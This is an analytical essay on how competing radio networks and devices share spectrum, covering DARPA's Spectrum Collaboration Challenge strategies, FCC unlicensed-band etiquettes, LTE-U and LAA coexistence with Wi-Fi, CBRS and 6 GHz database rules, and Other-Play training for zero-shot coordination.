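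For 2019, the team added several levels of aggression. Embedded Intelligence Research explains that the network re-evaluated its level once a second, using the scores that rivals reported over CIL. The key figure was 75% of the ensemble threshold.

| Situation | Zylinium's response |
|---|---|
| The weakest network is below 75% of the threshold | Step down one level every three seconds, to about 7 of the 20 MHz |
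| Every network is above 75% | Expand to about 17 MHz |
| Every network is above 75%, but Zylinium scores less than 80% of what it expects | Also let several of its radios transmit at once, at higher power |
| Zylinium itself is last | Go straight to the most aggressive level, even if others are struggling |

At the lowest level, the network took every rival's announced channels into account, but at the higher levels it avoided only the channels of networks below the threshold. The team acknowledges that the network then used far more spectrum than it needed, in order to disrupt other teams.

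The 75% rule was risky. Suppose the threshold is 100 and the weakest network is at 80. Every team then scores 80, so Zylinium gains nothing by expanding unless the weakest network keeps improving, and the expansion may prevent that. In one practice match, Zylinium repeatedly expanded to 17 MHz when the weakest network's score rose and dropped back to 7 MHz when the score fell. The team took this as evidence that its rule worked, but the same pattern would appear if Zylinium's expansion kept pushing the weakest network's score back down.

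Later in that match, the weak network stopped reporting its score, and Zylinium stopped counting it as a participant. Any norm that relies on reports can fail this way, because an agent in serious trouble may be unable to send them.

Taking more spectrum when in last place makes sense for a single network, since raising the lowest score raises everyone's. But if several networks do it, each can push another into last place and cause it to take more spectrum too.

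The teams also differed in how they protected incumbents. Zylinium weighted an incumbent's channel the same as one that three teams had requested, so it would use the incumbent's channel if each of the other channels had three requests. If an incumbent reported too much interference, Zylinium's network stopped sending everything except brief internal messages. BAM! Wireless lowered its power in steps, but by no more than 10 dB (a factor of ten), because it assumed that other teams would also lower theirs. An incumbent suffers from the combined interference of all the networks, so if one network cuts back, another may be able to carry on unchanged. Shea shows a match in which GatorWings blamed another team for the failure to protect an incumbent.

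### Why the final rewarded aggression

In the elimination rounds, a team's result was the sum of its scores over many matches. Each match had five networks, but up to ten teams were still in the competition. If a team jammed its rivals, all five networks in that match scored badly, including its own. The jamming team therefore fell behind the teams in other matches, which continued to collect points.

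In the final round, all five remaining teams played in every match, and their points depended on rank. Suppose the threshold is 100 and team A is heading for third place. If A pushes one rival's score down to 20, all five teams score 20 for that second. If A does this throughout the match, it ends in a draw. As Embedded Intelligence Research points out, a team that jammed everyone would get a draw at worst, whereas a team that held back too much would rank low.

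Under the scoring rule, a team that was ahead could also secure first place by keeping one rival below the threshold for the rest of the match. In any second when a network was below the threshold, every team's score rose by the same amount, so the ranking could not change. Shea lists "channels to jam" among the settings that GatorWings' radio could adjust, but doesn't say when the radio used this ability.

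Second-placed MarmotE reached the same conclusion as Zylinium about the scoring. Its members told Vanderbilt University that altruism was essential to survive the elimination rounds and that being fully competitive was the winning strategy in the final. Their network helped the weakest rival. It used full power and all available spectrum when the other networks were above the threshold, and pulled back when they were below it. The team was still changing its strategy in the last few weeks.

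Another competitor's paper, *Deep Learning for Frame Error Prediction using a DARPA Spectrum Collaboration Challenge* (2020), describes the threshold as a guarantee that "no team can win simply by being greedy". That fairly describes the elimination rounds, but in the final, a team could at least avoid a loss by being greedy.

Zylinium discovered late, in practice matches, that other teams were taking more spectrum than it considered fair. Embedded Intelligence Research calls the team's careful, low-impact design "a samurai sword for what was shaping up to be a gunfight" and names the late discovery as a main cause of the team's third-place finish. A losing team has reason to blame its rivals, but MarmotE's account of its own strategy supports this explanation.

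The three leading teams all programmed their networks to spare weak rivals and compete with strong ones. They had not agreed to do this, although they had watched one another during practice. They most likely made the same choice because they faced the same scoring rule. If so, their restraint would have lasted only as long as the rule did.

### GatorWings' decision engine

*Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Cooperative/Competitive Dynamic Spectrum Access* (Bowyer, Greene et al., 2019) describes the software that controlled GatorWings' network. The software divided the band into 40 overlapping channels and each channel into 10 time slots, which made 400 "pockets". Ten radios allow 90 possible sender-receiver pairs for each pocket, so there are about 90⁴⁰⁰ possible schedules. No program can search that many, so the software worked in steps. It chose which channels to use, then which traffic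 to carry, and finally which radio would transmit in each pocket. The choice of channels largely determined how the network affected its rivals.

GatorWings developed two ways to choose channels. One was a set of hand-written rules, which engineers call an expert system. With two rivals in the match, the rules were as follows:

| Rivals' reported scores | GatorWings' response |
|---|---|
| Both below the threshold and far below GatorWings | Cut the number of channels sharply |
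| One above the threshold, the other far below it | Keep the same number, but avoid the struggling rival's channels |
| At least one below the threshold, but both close to it | Add one channel |
| Both above the threshold, neither ahead of GatorWings | Add one channel |
| Both above the threshold, one ahead of GatorWings | Add channels in proportion to the gap |

The GatorWings network first took channels that nobody else was using. If it needed more, it took those of rivals that were above the threshold or ahead of GatorWings, and it left the channels of struggling rivals until last. Shea and Wong write in *A Deep Q-Learning Dynamic Spectrum Sharing Experiment* that, in a later version of the software, the purpose of using a higher-scoring rival's channels was both to gain capacity and to interfere with a team that was doing better.

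### Learned against hand-written control

The other method was reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions work best. GatorWings could recognize individual rivals by the characteristics of their CIL messages, so it trained a separate learner for each. Each learner took five inputs: GatorWings' score relative to the threshold, the rival's score relative to the threshold, whether the rival was the weakest in the match, how much spectrum the rival used, and how much of that spectrum GatorWings was also using. It then chose how much of the rival's spectrum to use.

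The method, called SARSA, estimates the value Q of taking action A in situation S. After each step, it corrects the estimate:

Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α [ R + γ Q(S′, A′) − Q(S, A) ]

R is the match score the network just received, and S′ and A′ are the next situation and action. γ is the discount factor, and α sets the size of the correction. If an action turns out better than expected, its estimated value rises. After training, the network picks the action with the highest value.

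Even with each fact rounded to a few levels, there were 80,000 possible situations with 20 actions in each, which made 1.6 million values to learn for every rival. At one decision per second, a 900-second match would provide at most 900 examples, so the team used a neural network to estimate the missing values.

Bowyer and colleagues compared the two methods in ten pairs of practice matches, each pair against the same two rivals. The hand-written rules won four pairs, the learner won one, and the other five were about equal. This is weak evidence, because two equally good methods would split five decided pairs at least this unevenly 37.5% of the time. The networks' positions could also differ between the two matches in a pair, which changed how much the networks interfered with each other.

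The learner sometimes lost because it used too many channels. The team attributes this to its having learned from many different layouts. Using many channels scores well when networks are far enough apart to reuse the same frequencies, so it may have been the best policy on average, even though it did harm when networks were close together. The five facts did not include the distance between networks.

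In one pair of matches, both rivals reported high scores while scoring poorly. The hand-written rules treated the reports as accurate and expanded to more channels, but the learner used few channels, apparently because it had learned that these rivals' reports were unreliable. Neither method scored well, since the rivals performed badly either way. The learner's choice still shows an advantage of learning about each rival separately, provided that the rivals do not change.

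In the last few weeks of the competition, the rival radios changed. Shea says that the learner "couldn't catch up" and that the team switched to the hand-written rules. The learner trained on past matches and then used a fixed policy, so a rival's software update could make its knowledge of that rival outdated. An engineer could change a rule immediately. Developers that update their AI agents every few weeks would cause one another the same problem.

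The day after the final, DARPA instead said that GatorWings had gone one step beyond basic rule-based systems and used reinforcement learning to optimize each pocket of spectrum. Shea's account is more convincing because he co-led the team and had little reason to play down its use of machine learning. DARPA's announcement also does not match the published design, in which the learner only helped choose channels and conventional optimization filled the pockets. The win is therefore poor evidence that learned strategies beat hand-written ones among rivals.

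Hand-written rules can be hard to beat even when there are no rivals. *Multi-Agent Spectrum Sharing* (2026) tested radars that share spectrum without communicating, and a hand-written method earned the highest average reward in every test with a single radar.

### The later deep Q-learning experiment

After the competition, Shea and Wong tried deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network to estimate the value of every action directly from a larger set of inputs, including the distances between networks. In DARPA's scenario of soldiers sweeping a city, five teams of ten radios shared 20 channels. Every second, each team's learner chose how many channels to use, and a hand-written procedure then picked which ones.

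Over five runs, the learners averaged 16,751 points, 48% more than the 11,313 points scored with a fixed share of four channels each. The worst learning run scored far above the best fixed-share run, so chance does not explain the difference. A network with the whole band to itself scored 26,058.

The learners gained by reusing frequencies. They usually chose five channels per team, 25 in total, although only 20 existed. In the run the paper examines most closely, two teams far apart settled on the same five channels, while the other three, which were too close together to share, kept to separate ones.

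How much the learning itself contributed is less clear. The hand-written procedure decided which teams would overlap. Shea and Wong did not test a fixed share of five channels, which might have achieved much of the same gain.

The experiment also removed the rivalry. All five teams used the same radio design and the same learning method. The researchers set the ensemble threshold at the maximum possible score, so every team always received the score of the lowest-scoring team in the match, and none could benefit by harming another. The result shows that learners with a common goal can find spare capacity, a much easier task than the one GatorWings' learner failed.

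### Did the shared messages help?

DARPA never ran matches without CIL, so the evidence on its value comes from smaller tests. Stojadinovic and colleagues, from Rutgers University and the Belgian research centre imec, tested only the announcements of planned spectrum use. Their tests used 32 channels and between 8 and 40 transmitter-receiver pairs. In each one-second slot, every pair picked a channel at random. Without announcements, all pairs transmitted, and those on the same channel lost more than 99% of their data. With announcements, a pair that had picked the same channel as N others transmitted with probability 1/(N + 1).

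Announcements raised total throughput by about 5% of the theoretical maximum with 8 pairs and by more than 12% with 40. The relative improvement was larger. With 40 pairs, the chance that a pair has its channel to itself is (31/32)³⁹, or 29%, and an increase of 12 percentage points on that base is an improvement of more than 40%.

The test also used a poor response to the announcements, because a pair that saw a conflict could only stay silent, even if other channels were free. If pairs had moved to free channels instead, all 8 could have transmitted in every slot, whereas backing off gets them to about 85% of the maximum. With 40 pairs, moving could have achieved 80%, compared with about 43% for backing off.

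The back-off rule also depends on honesty, because the announcements reveal when two pairs have picked the same channel but don't stop either from exploiting the conflict. If both follow the rule, each gets through a quarter of the time. If one ignores it and always transmits, that pair gets through half the time and the other never does.

Near the end of the 2018 phase, Zylinium switched off the part of its software that used collaboration messages, so its radios relied on sensing. Embedded Intelligence Research reports that using rivals' announcements brought a "huge performance improvement" over sensing alone, and illustrates this with a single pair of results.

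The two findings are compatible because the tests used different baselines and measures. Without announcements, the pairs in the Rutgers and imec test chose blindly, while Zylinium's radios could still sense the spectrum. A blind baseline should make announcements look more useful, but Zylinium's network could do more with them because it could move to a free channel. Stojadinovic and colleagues measured delivered data, while Zylinium used the competition score, which brief failures reduce sharply.

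If a traffic stream has a waiting period of ten seconds, as in the earlier scoring example, and each second succeeds independently of the others, the stream earns points 57% of the time when 95% of seconds succeed (0.95¹¹). It earns points 90% of the time when 99% succeed. Raising delivery by only 4 percentage points therefore raises the score by more than half. For AI agents, announcements may likewise matter more for long jobs that fail if anything interrupts them than for many small, independent requests.

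CIL would probably have helped more if the reports had been accurate. Purdue University's team found that rivals' reported locations and spectrum use were often wrong, which discouraged it from making the network more collaborative. The team admitted that its own reports were often inaccurate too, because no single radio had all the information. It recommended that DARPA check reports of spectrum use, scores and locations.

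GatorWings and Zylinium also used reported scores to decide which rivals to spare and which to interfere with, so a team that was doing well had reason to hide it. Bowyer and colleagues note that when every rival reported only the threshold, as the competition allowed, GatorWings could not use its hand-written rules to work out how well any of them was doing.

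## Sharing rules in real radio bands

A radio regulator can decide which devices go on sale, but unlike DARPA, it can't tie a manufacturer's reward to how well a competitor's devices work. Regulators have used their power over sales in different ways. In the United States, the FCC imposed a detailed etiquette on one unlicensed band in the 1990s, then for two decades refused to impose one on the busiest of the other unlicensed bands.

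### The Part 15 bargain

Most unlicensed devices in the US operate under Part 15 of the FCC's rules. Carter, in *Policy Lessons from Personal Communications Services*, reduces the arrangement to five conditions:

- Users gain no right to keep using any frequency.
- They must accept all interference, including from other unlicensed devices.
- They must not cause harmful interference.
- They must stop transmitting if the FCC tells them they are causing it.
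- The manufacturer must have the equipment authorised before importing or marketing it.

The rules also cap power, and in exchange users need no licence. In three of the most heavily used bands, around 915 MHz, 2.4 GHz and 5.8 GHz, the limit for the more powerful types of device is 1 watt. Most devices use less to save battery power.

The bargain mainly protects licensed users. According to CommLawBlog, someone who complains to the FCC that a neighbour's equipment is interfering with their cordless phone will get a polite reply but no help. Carter reports that the FCC acted on 3,838 interference cases between 2000 and 2004, of which only 65 (1.7%) involved Part 15, and suggests that device approval may explain the low number. But the FCC usually has no grounds to act when one unlicensed device drowns out another, so the count is weak evidence of how well unlicensed devices share with each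 other.

### An etiquette written in advance

In 1993, the FCC set aside frequencies near 1.9 GHz for unlicensed personal communications services (PCS), meaning cordless phones, office phone systems and wireless data networks. It expected rival manufacturers to fill the band, so it required every device to follow an etiquette that the industry had developed. WINForum, an alliance of technology companies that wanted to use the band, wrote *Comments on the Spectrum Etiquette* (1993).

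The FCC's *Specific requirements for isochronous devices operating in the 1920-1930 MHz sub-band* covers the half of the band meant for voice. In outline, a device had to proceed as follows:

1. Search for a free slot, starting near the bottom of the band if its signal is narrow and near the top if it is wide.
2. Listen to the slot for at least 10 milliseconds. The slot counts as free if nothing in it is more than 1,000 times as strong as the background noise.
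3. If the slot is free, start transmitting, and listen again after eight hours at the latest.
4. Stop unless the receiving device acknowledges within one second, and then at least every 30 seconds.
5. If the slot is busy, try another, or wait until it is free and then for a random time between 10 and 150 milliseconds.

The search order is called channel packing. The voice band had eight channels of 1.25 MHz. Eight narrow devices that use 0.1 MHz each could block every channel for wide devices if each settled in a different channel. If they pack together at the bottom of the band, they fit into one channel and leave seven free.

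The acknowledgement rule frees a slot when nobody is receiving. The etiquette also included rules against using several devices to get around its limits. The eight-hour limit applied to "a device or group of cooperating devices", so two devices could not hold a slot indefinitely by passing it back and forth. Another clause treated cooperating devices within a metre of each other as one device and let them occupy at most three of the eight channels. Distance is a rough test of common ownership, but a laboratory can measure it.

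### How a device could obey and still be greedy

Durga Satapathy and Jon Peha studied whether this etiquette would restrain self-interested designers. *The Path Towards Efficient Coexistence in Unlicensed Spectrum* (Peha, 2000) summarises the results. Satapathy and Peha call a device greedy if it wastes shared spectrum to serve its own design goals, such as lower cost or shorter delays. For example, a device that holds its slot while it has nothing to send avoids having to win it again. Peha compares this to America Online's customers, who, once the company stopped charging by the hour, stayed logged on for hours to avoid reconnecting.

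In their game-theoretic analysis, a device in the PCS band could sometimes improve its performance by transmitting for longer than it needed to, and a neighbour's best reply was to transmit for considerably longer still. Suppose two devices always have data and take turns of 10 milliseconds each. If A stretches its turns to 30 milliseconds, it gets 75% of the channel. If B replies with turns of 90 milliseconds, B gets 75%, and A waits nine times as long for each turn as it did at the start. The eight-hour limit is far too long to stop this escalation.

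Something similar had already happened on citizens' band radio, an unlicensed service popular with drivers. When the channels became crowded, many users bought more powerful transmitters. That made the crowding worse, and more users did the same.

Satapathy and Peha (1998), in *Etiquette modification for unlicensed spectrum*, argue that the remedy is better regulation of access, and they offer several solutions that vary in effectiveness and in how much they reduce performance. The basic idea is to penalize a device more as it consumes more spectrum. Besides the longer listening period mentioned earlier, the penalty could be a lower power limit or a stricter definition of a free channel. The PCS etiquette already had a mild version of this for power, since it let lower-power devices treat a slot as free at a higher noise level, but it had no comparable rule for duration.

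The penalty must be set carefully, because it can push devices into ever shorter turns. Suppose a device must hear silence for a tenth of the length of its last transmission before it sends again. After turns of 30 milliseconds, A has to wait for 3 milliseconds of silence, while B needs only 1 after its turns of 10. B always starts first, and if it always has data, A never transmits. A's best reply is to cut its turns to 9 milliseconds, which shuts out B until B cuts its own further. If each turn also needs half a millisecond to set up, turns of 1 millisecond waste at least a third of the channel's time. A workable penalty therefore needs a minimum length below which a shorter turn gives no advantage, and some randomness so that no device is shut out.

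### Why the PCS band stayed nearly empty

Greed never became a problem in the PCS band because hardly anyone used it. Carter found that only 27 original devices had been authorised for the band by 2006, none of them in the half meant for data. The FCC had reassigned that half in 2004, part of it to the mobile operator Nextel. Wi-Fi, which offered similar functions in other bands and didn't have to follow such an etiquette, sold very well.

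Opponents of mandated etiquettes often cite this history. The Technology Liberation Front, a policy blog sceptical of regulation, calls the band a "wireless graveyard" and partly blames the cost of building devices that follow a complex etiquette. WINForum itself later listed the strict etiquette among the causes, along with the slow removal of the band's incumbents.

Those incumbents operated fixed microwave links, and device makers had to pay to move them. The charge began at $20 a handset, and the clearing organisation took on more than $60 million in liabilities, so it would have needed to collect on about three million handsets. Benkler (2012) explains in *Open Wireless vs. Licensed Spectrum* that because a portable device can turn up anywhere, manufacturers could not sell one widely until the links were gone everywhere, and few would pay in without knowing when that would happen. The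 FCC had also split the band into small pieces with different rules. Benkler thinks the fees and the fragmentation are probably enough to explain the failure, which makes the etiquette's own effect hard to isolate.

The later history supports Benkler. Cordless phones eventually built a substantial market in the voice half, after the incumbents had left and the charge had fallen to 50 cents. They did so while obeying the listening rule, the part of the etiquette that matters most for sharing. The FCC dropped only the packing rule in 2004, although Carter reports that it dropped both. The FCC described listening as a current requirement in 2012, and its rules still contained that requirement in July 2026.

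### Too early, then too late

The FCC first refused to impose an etiquette on another band in 1997, when it opened parts of the 5 GHz band. It had proposed a simple listen-before-talk rule, but the companies that commented overwhelmingly opposed it. According to the FCC, Motorola argued that listening would not control interference in buildings with many rooms and hallways. Others pointed out that video and voice need to transmit at fixed moments and cannot wait for the channel to clear. Cylink, a small manufacturer, objected to a temporary etiquette, arguing that only large companies could afford to risk guessing what the permanent one would be.

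WINForum doubted that simple limits on power and channels would be enough for fair access, and wanted industry to write the rules. The government's spectrum agency wanted devices to monitor channels to protect radar. The FCC accepted that an etiquette can help different devices gain equal access. But nobody had built the devices yet, an industry agreement would take at least a year, and the FCC expected power limits to achieve most of the same result.

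By 2004, when the FCC considered the question for the 915 MHz, 2.4 GHz and 5.8 GHz bands, the objection had reversed. These bands were already full of devices that would be exempt from a new rule, so the FCC doubted that restricting only new devices would help.

Cellnet, which made radios for reading utility meters, then asked the FCC to reconsider. In the dispute that followed, described in the FCC's *Modification of Parts 2 and 15 of the Commission's Rules* (2007), each company defended the rule that suited its own products. Cellnet's transmitters shared the 915 MHz band with new equipment that ran continuously at full power, and the company complained that no design could avoid this interference. Itron, another maker of meter-reading equipment, agreed. Motorola replied that unlicensed devices faced a bigger threat from licensed and industrial equipment than from one another, and that an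 etiquette might stifle new products. Cellnet responded that Motorola was itself developing equipment that made full use of the limits.

Cellnet's proposal resembled Satapathy and Peha's penalty. A device could transmit at a full watt only if it stayed silent for 90% of every 0.4 seconds, and devices that transmitted for longer would have to use less power. In CommLawBlog's example, a transmitter of 1 milliwatt or less could run all the time. If the limits between those points followed an even logarithmic scale, a 30-milliwatt Wi-Fi access point could transmit about 32% of the time. That limit would be more noticeable in a busy café than in most homes.

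The rule would have done the most harm to small companies that sell rural broadband over powerful, always-on links. But unless it counted transmitters in one place as a single transmitter, these companies could have got around it. Ten transmitters, each on for a tenth of the time, could take turns and fill the channel completely.

In *Unlicensed Devices and Equipment Approval* (2014), the FCC gave its final refusal to require an etiquette in the 915 MHz band. It had approved more than 2,500 further devices for the band since 2007 and took this as a sign that the band was working. Older devices would still be exempt from any etiquette, and nobody had described one that all the existing types could follow. The number of approvals is weak evidence because it shows only that manufacturers wanted to sell into the band, which they might also do while performance was getting worse.

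Peha warned in 2000 that the time for agreeing on rules would be short, because each year adds devices whose owners will resist a change. The FCC's reasons for not adopting a rule support this. In 1997 it knew too little about the devices at 5 GHz to write one, and by 2004 the other bands had too many devices for one to work.

### LTE meets Wi-Fi at 5 GHz

Wi-Fi became the main user of the 5 GHz band. Wi-Fi devices listen before they transmit because the industry's own standard requires it, though US rules never required it for sharing with other unlicensed devices. That became important around 2014, when mobile operators planned to use the band for LTE. LTE base stations schedule every transmission and, in licensed spectrum, don't need to listen for other networks.

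The version called LTE-U added a duty cycle. The base station estimates how busy the channel is, transmits for part of each cycle and stays silent for the rest, which leaves gaps for Wi-Fi. But it doesn't check for silence before switching back on, so it can interrupt a Wi-Fi transmission.

How much airtime that wastes depends on the length of the cycle. Suppose Wi-Fi sends bursts of 4 milliseconds and LTE-U is on half the time. If LTE-U's silent periods last 40 milliseconds, it destroys one Wi-Fi burst per cycle, which on average wastes 2 of the 40 milliseconds, or 5%. If they last only 10 milliseconds, the waste is 20%. Long cycles are therefore more efficient, but they interrupt a phone call over Wi-Fi for 40 milliseconds at a time.

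The operator also chooses its own share of the channel. If it takes half, the split is equal with one Wi-Fi network nearby, but with three, each of them gets only a sixth. LTE-U equipment was meant to count nearby networks and adjust its share, so fairness depended on the operator counting honestly, even though it gained from a low count.

The other version, licensed assisted access (LAA), became an international standard in 2016. An LAA base station listens before transmitting, waits a random time and limits the length of each transmission, much as Wi-Fi does. European rules for the 5 GHz band already required listening, which ruled out LTE-U there. In the US both versions were legal. The Technology Liberation Front pointed out that under Part 15 a newcomer owed Wi-Fi no protection, and that tens of millions of other unlicensed devices, from garage door openers to toys, didn't listen either.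 Wi-Fi users had come to rely on others listening first, though US law didn't guarantee it. Krishnamurthy, Murtazashvili and Weiss treat mobile services in the unlicensed band as a property-rights mismatch, in which existing rights fail to coordinate users once technology changes.

### The test plan

Tests by companies with a stake in the outcome produced opposite results. Qualcomm, which developed LTE-U, reported that LTE-U could coexist with Wi-Fi better than another Wi-Fi network did. Google and CableLabs, the research laboratory of a cable industry that runs many Wi-Fi hotspots, reported serious harm to Wi-Fi. They disagreed partly about how far apart the networks should be in a realistic test.

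The Wi-Fi Alliance, the trade body that certifies Wi-Fi products, brought the two sides together and published a coexistence test plan in September 2016. Under the plan, a laboratory measures how much a Wi-Fi network's performance drops when a second Wi-Fi network is added, then replaces the second network with LTE-U equipment and checks that the first network does not perform substantially worse. Qualcomm complained that the plan was biased against LTE-U. The plan did favour the incumbents in one sense, because it judged LTE-U by the effect Wi-Fi networks already had on each other.

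In February 2017, the FCC authorised the first LTE-U base stations, made by Ericsson and Nokia. It said it understood that they had passed the industry's tests, but that it did not require them to. The FCC avoided writing sharing rules itself, but the mobile industry had a reason to accept such rules because the FCC might otherwise delay approval. In the end, operators moved to LAA and made little use of LTE-U.

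### Obeying the rule and still sharing unfairly

LAA did not remove the conflict, because "listen first" does not specify how faint a signal a device should wait for. Engineers measure signal strength in dBm, a scale on which a drop of 10 means a signal ten times weaker. The last column of the table below assumes that all transmitters have the same power, that a signal measures −62 dBm at 10 metres, and that its strength is inversely proportional to distance to the power 3.5.

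| Listener | Waits for | Threshold | Waits up to a distance of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi | Wi-Fi | −82 dBm | 37 m |
| LAA | any signal | −72 dBm | 19 m |
| Wi-Fi | LAA or LTE-U | −62 dBm | 10 m |

Wi-Fi devices can detect weaker signals from each other than from LTE because they recognise the pattern at the start of a Wi-Fi transmission. They can detect LTE only as raw energy.

At 15 metres, LAA waits for Wi-Fi but Wi-Fi does not wait for LAA, so LAA is at a disadvantage. At 30 metres, neither waits, although two Wi-Fi networks would wait for each other. Suppose a laptop between the two transmitters receives its own access point at −70 dBm and the LAA signal at −75 dBm, with noise at −94 dBm. By the formula used earlier for data rates, it could get 8.0 bits/s/Hz with the channel to itself and 4.0 if the transmitters took turns. When both transmit at once, as their standards allow, it gets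 2.0.

Devices with identical thresholds can also end up with unequal shares of airtime if one transmits for longer each time it wins the channel. If LAA and Wi-Fi win the channel equally often, but LAA transmits for 8 milliseconds each time and Wi-Fi for 2, LAA gets 80% of their combined airtime.

Two Wi-Fi devices can share a channel fairly in more than one way. For example, one may have a strong link that carries 54 megabits per second and the other a weak link that carries 6. If they alternate packets of the same size, the slow device's packets take nine times as long, so it occupies the channel 90% of the time and both devices get 5.4 megabits per second. This satisfies max-min fairness. Proportional fairness would give each device half the time, so the fast one would get 27 megabits per second and the slow one 3. A rule about when to transmit always builds in some such standard, whether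 or not its designers chose it deliberately.

### A database as referee

Under FCC rules, databases manage access to the Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS) band, between 3.55 and 3.7 GHz, in three tiers. Incumbents such as naval radar come first, followed by holders of local priority licences, each for 10 MHz. Everyone else may use what remains, which is 80 MHz according to the Wireless Broadband Alliance's *Why spectrum sharing?*, and more where the higher tiers are absent.

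A base station must register its location with an approved database and may transmit only on the frequencies and at the power that the database grants. Sensors along the coast detect naval radar. Once they report it, the database has five minutes to move the affected base stations to other frequencies or shut them down. Several competing companies run these databases, and they exchange records every night so that their grants don't conflict.

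This design removes most of the guesswork that an etiquette involves. A base station does not have to detect a faint radar signal itself, and the database covers networks that cannot detect each other. The design also gives the regulator a record of who was authorised to transmit where. Commercial service began in 2020, and the priority licences raised about $4.6 billion at auction that year. ITIF's *Spectrum Sharing Holy Grail or False Hope* (2022) notes that supporters of sharing call the band a success and that large telecommunications companies rely on it.

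But the databases mainly enforce priority. Users in the lowest tier have no protection from one another, and a database may grant the same channel to two neighbours. The FCC only requires these users to cooperate in choosing frequencies. Rivals with equal rights still have nearly the same problem as at 5 GHz, except that they can find out who their neighbours are.

### The 6 GHz band

In 2020 the FCC opened 5.925 to 7.125 GHz to unlicensed devices, which more than doubled the spectrum available to Wi-Fi. The band already carried many fixed microwave links, and this time the FCC protected them without moving them. Indoor access points must use low power, run on mains electricity and have antennas that the owner cannot replace, because these requirements make them hard to use outdoors. More powerful access points may operate in parts of the band if they report their location to a database once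 a day and use only the frequencies it permits. The FCC later allowed very-low-power portable devices, and in January 2026 it added a class of outdoor devices that may use more power if they avoid certain frequencies inside mapped zones.

The indoor devices also have to use a "contention-based protocol", meaning any procedure that manages competing attempts to use the same channel and gives other devices a reasonable chance to transmit. In tests, they have to detect other signals at −62 dBm or weaker. With these rules, the FCC adopted much of what it had rejected between 1997 and 2014. It had already tried a similar requirement in part of what is now the CBRS band. At 6 GHz there were no older unlicensed devices to exempt, and twenty years of Wi-Fi had shown that listening before transmitting worked in mass-market products.

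The European Union opened a smaller range, from 5.945 to 6.425 GHz, to low-power indoor and very-low-power portable devices in 2021. In November 2025 its spectrum advisers recommended reserving most of the range above that for mobile networks. European manufacturers can usually declare for themselves that a device meets the official technical standard, while US rules require an approved body to certify a Wi-Fi device before sale. The European standard for 6 GHz applies the same detection rule to every technology, which removes the mismatch between Wi-Fi and LTE that caused trouble at 5 GHz.

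### What made rules last

Testing devices before sale has the best record. One test covers millions of identical devices, and it happens while the manufacturer still needs the regulator's approval. *Managing Shared Access to a Spectrum Commons* (Lehr and Crowcroft, 2006) includes an established way of verifying conformance in its minimal list of rules for a shared band. But certification is reliable only if the device stays as it was when tested. US rules require equipment in parts of the 5 GHz band to detect radar and switch to another channel. Some broadband providers turned that function off in certified equipment, interfered with airport weather radars and were fined.

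The rules that survived also tend to set limits that an outsider can measure, such as power, listening time or a detection threshold. One provision of the PCS etiquette instead depended on intent, forbidding certain devices to spread over more spectrum "for the purpose of denying fair access". An inspector enforcing it would have to establish the manufacturer's purpose, which is difficult because a design meant to deny others access looks much like one meant as a precaution.

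The case for having few manufacturers is weaker. Having few does make agreement easier. A small group with similar products could agree on the PCS etiquette before the band opened, and a limited number of companies could argue over the LTE-U test plan in person, but nobody could find a common rule for the thousands of approved products at 915 MHz. However, the PCS band showed that an agreement reached this way is not necessarily good, and incumbents may be able to write the terms for newcomers.

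Lehr and Crowcroft also want rules to be reversible. This is difficult because a regulator that changes the rules for new devices can't easily change the ones already in people's homes. Devices that depend on a database are easier to redirect, since the database's instructions can change overnight.

### Frozen technology or rewarded greed

The evidence that etiquettes freeze technology is mixed. A listening rule kept LTE-U out of Europe, but mobile operators responded with LAA, which could share the band under that rule. Wi-Fi also grew in Europe much as it did in the US, which had no such rule. The PCS etiquette was far more prescriptive, fixing channel widths, search order and reaction times before anyone knew how people would want to use the band. A rule of that kind is more likely to freeze technology than one that states what a device must achieve and lets engineers decide how.

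The opposite fear, that greed would ruin bands without an etiquette, has not come true on the scale its proponents expected. FCC economists estimated from their 2008 experiment that such bands could lose more than half their value, but Wi-Fi continued to spread. Power limits kept most interference local, batteries gave designers their own reason to keep transmissions short and low-powered, and Wi-Fi's voluntary standard supplied an etiquette that the law did not require. These protections are weakest for mains-powered equipment that transmits all day, which is where Cellnet ran into the problem. LTE-U then showed that a voluntary etiquette binds only those who adopt the standard. Its makers agreed to tests when they needed approval from a regulator that Wi-Fi's supporters were lobbying. A newcomer that needed nobody's approval would have had less reason to agree.

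## Experiments on agents that meet without shared conventions

The SC2 networks had a common message format and years of practice matches, and Wi-Fi devices from rival manufacturers follow a written standard. AI agents from different companies may have none of these when they meet, like the two agents that collided every even minute because each followed its own rule for taking turns. Several experiments have tested whether separately built agents can find the same rule when all of them are meant to cooperate.

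### How training with copies produces private conventions

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a lever game to show a weakness of self-play, a common method in which an agent learns by playing with copies of itself. In the game, two agents each pull one of ten levers without seeing the other's choice. If they pull the same lever, each scores 1 point for any of the first nine levers or 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, they score nothing.

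In a game with ten levers, two agents score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. During self-play, an agent's copies happen to match on one of the 1-point levers, say the fourth, and the reward reinforces that choice until they always pull it. Another company's agent, trained the same way, settles on the seventh. Each agent gets the maximum score with its own copies, but the two score nothing together. Because the nine levers are interchangeable, two separately trained agents match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. They could have scored 0.9 by both pulling the tenth lever, the only one that stands out, but self-play trains them not to pull it because copies score more by matching on any of the others.

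Zero-shot coordination is the task of succeeding with an unfamiliar partner on the first attempt. In 2010, Stone and colleagues posed a similar problem called ad hoc teamwork, such as when a robot joins an unfamiliar football team. The newcomer's teammates may be of any kind, and it usually learns about them as it plays. A zero-shot agent has no time to learn, but it can assume that its partner's designers also prepared their agent to work with strangers.

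### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues' remedy, Other-Play, trains an agent not to rely on choices that a stranger could just as easily make differently:

1. The designer lists the game's symmetries, which are the ways of relabelling it that leave the rules and payoffs unchanged. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine equal levers is a symmetry.
2. In each training game, the program gives each copy its own random relabelling, so one copy's fourth lever may be the other's seventh.
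3. The copies learn from their joint score. "Pull the fourth lever" now succeeds one time in nine, while the 0.9 lever succeeds every time because no relabelling moves it.
4. After training, the agent plays the game with its ordinary labels.

Self-play maximizes J(π₁, π₂), the average score when strategies π₁ and π₂ play together. Other-Play maximizes the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ. Hu and colleagues prove that if one designer uses Other-Play, the partner's designer cannot do better by using another method. The designers still have to agree on the training method, but that agreement can replace a separate convention for every game.

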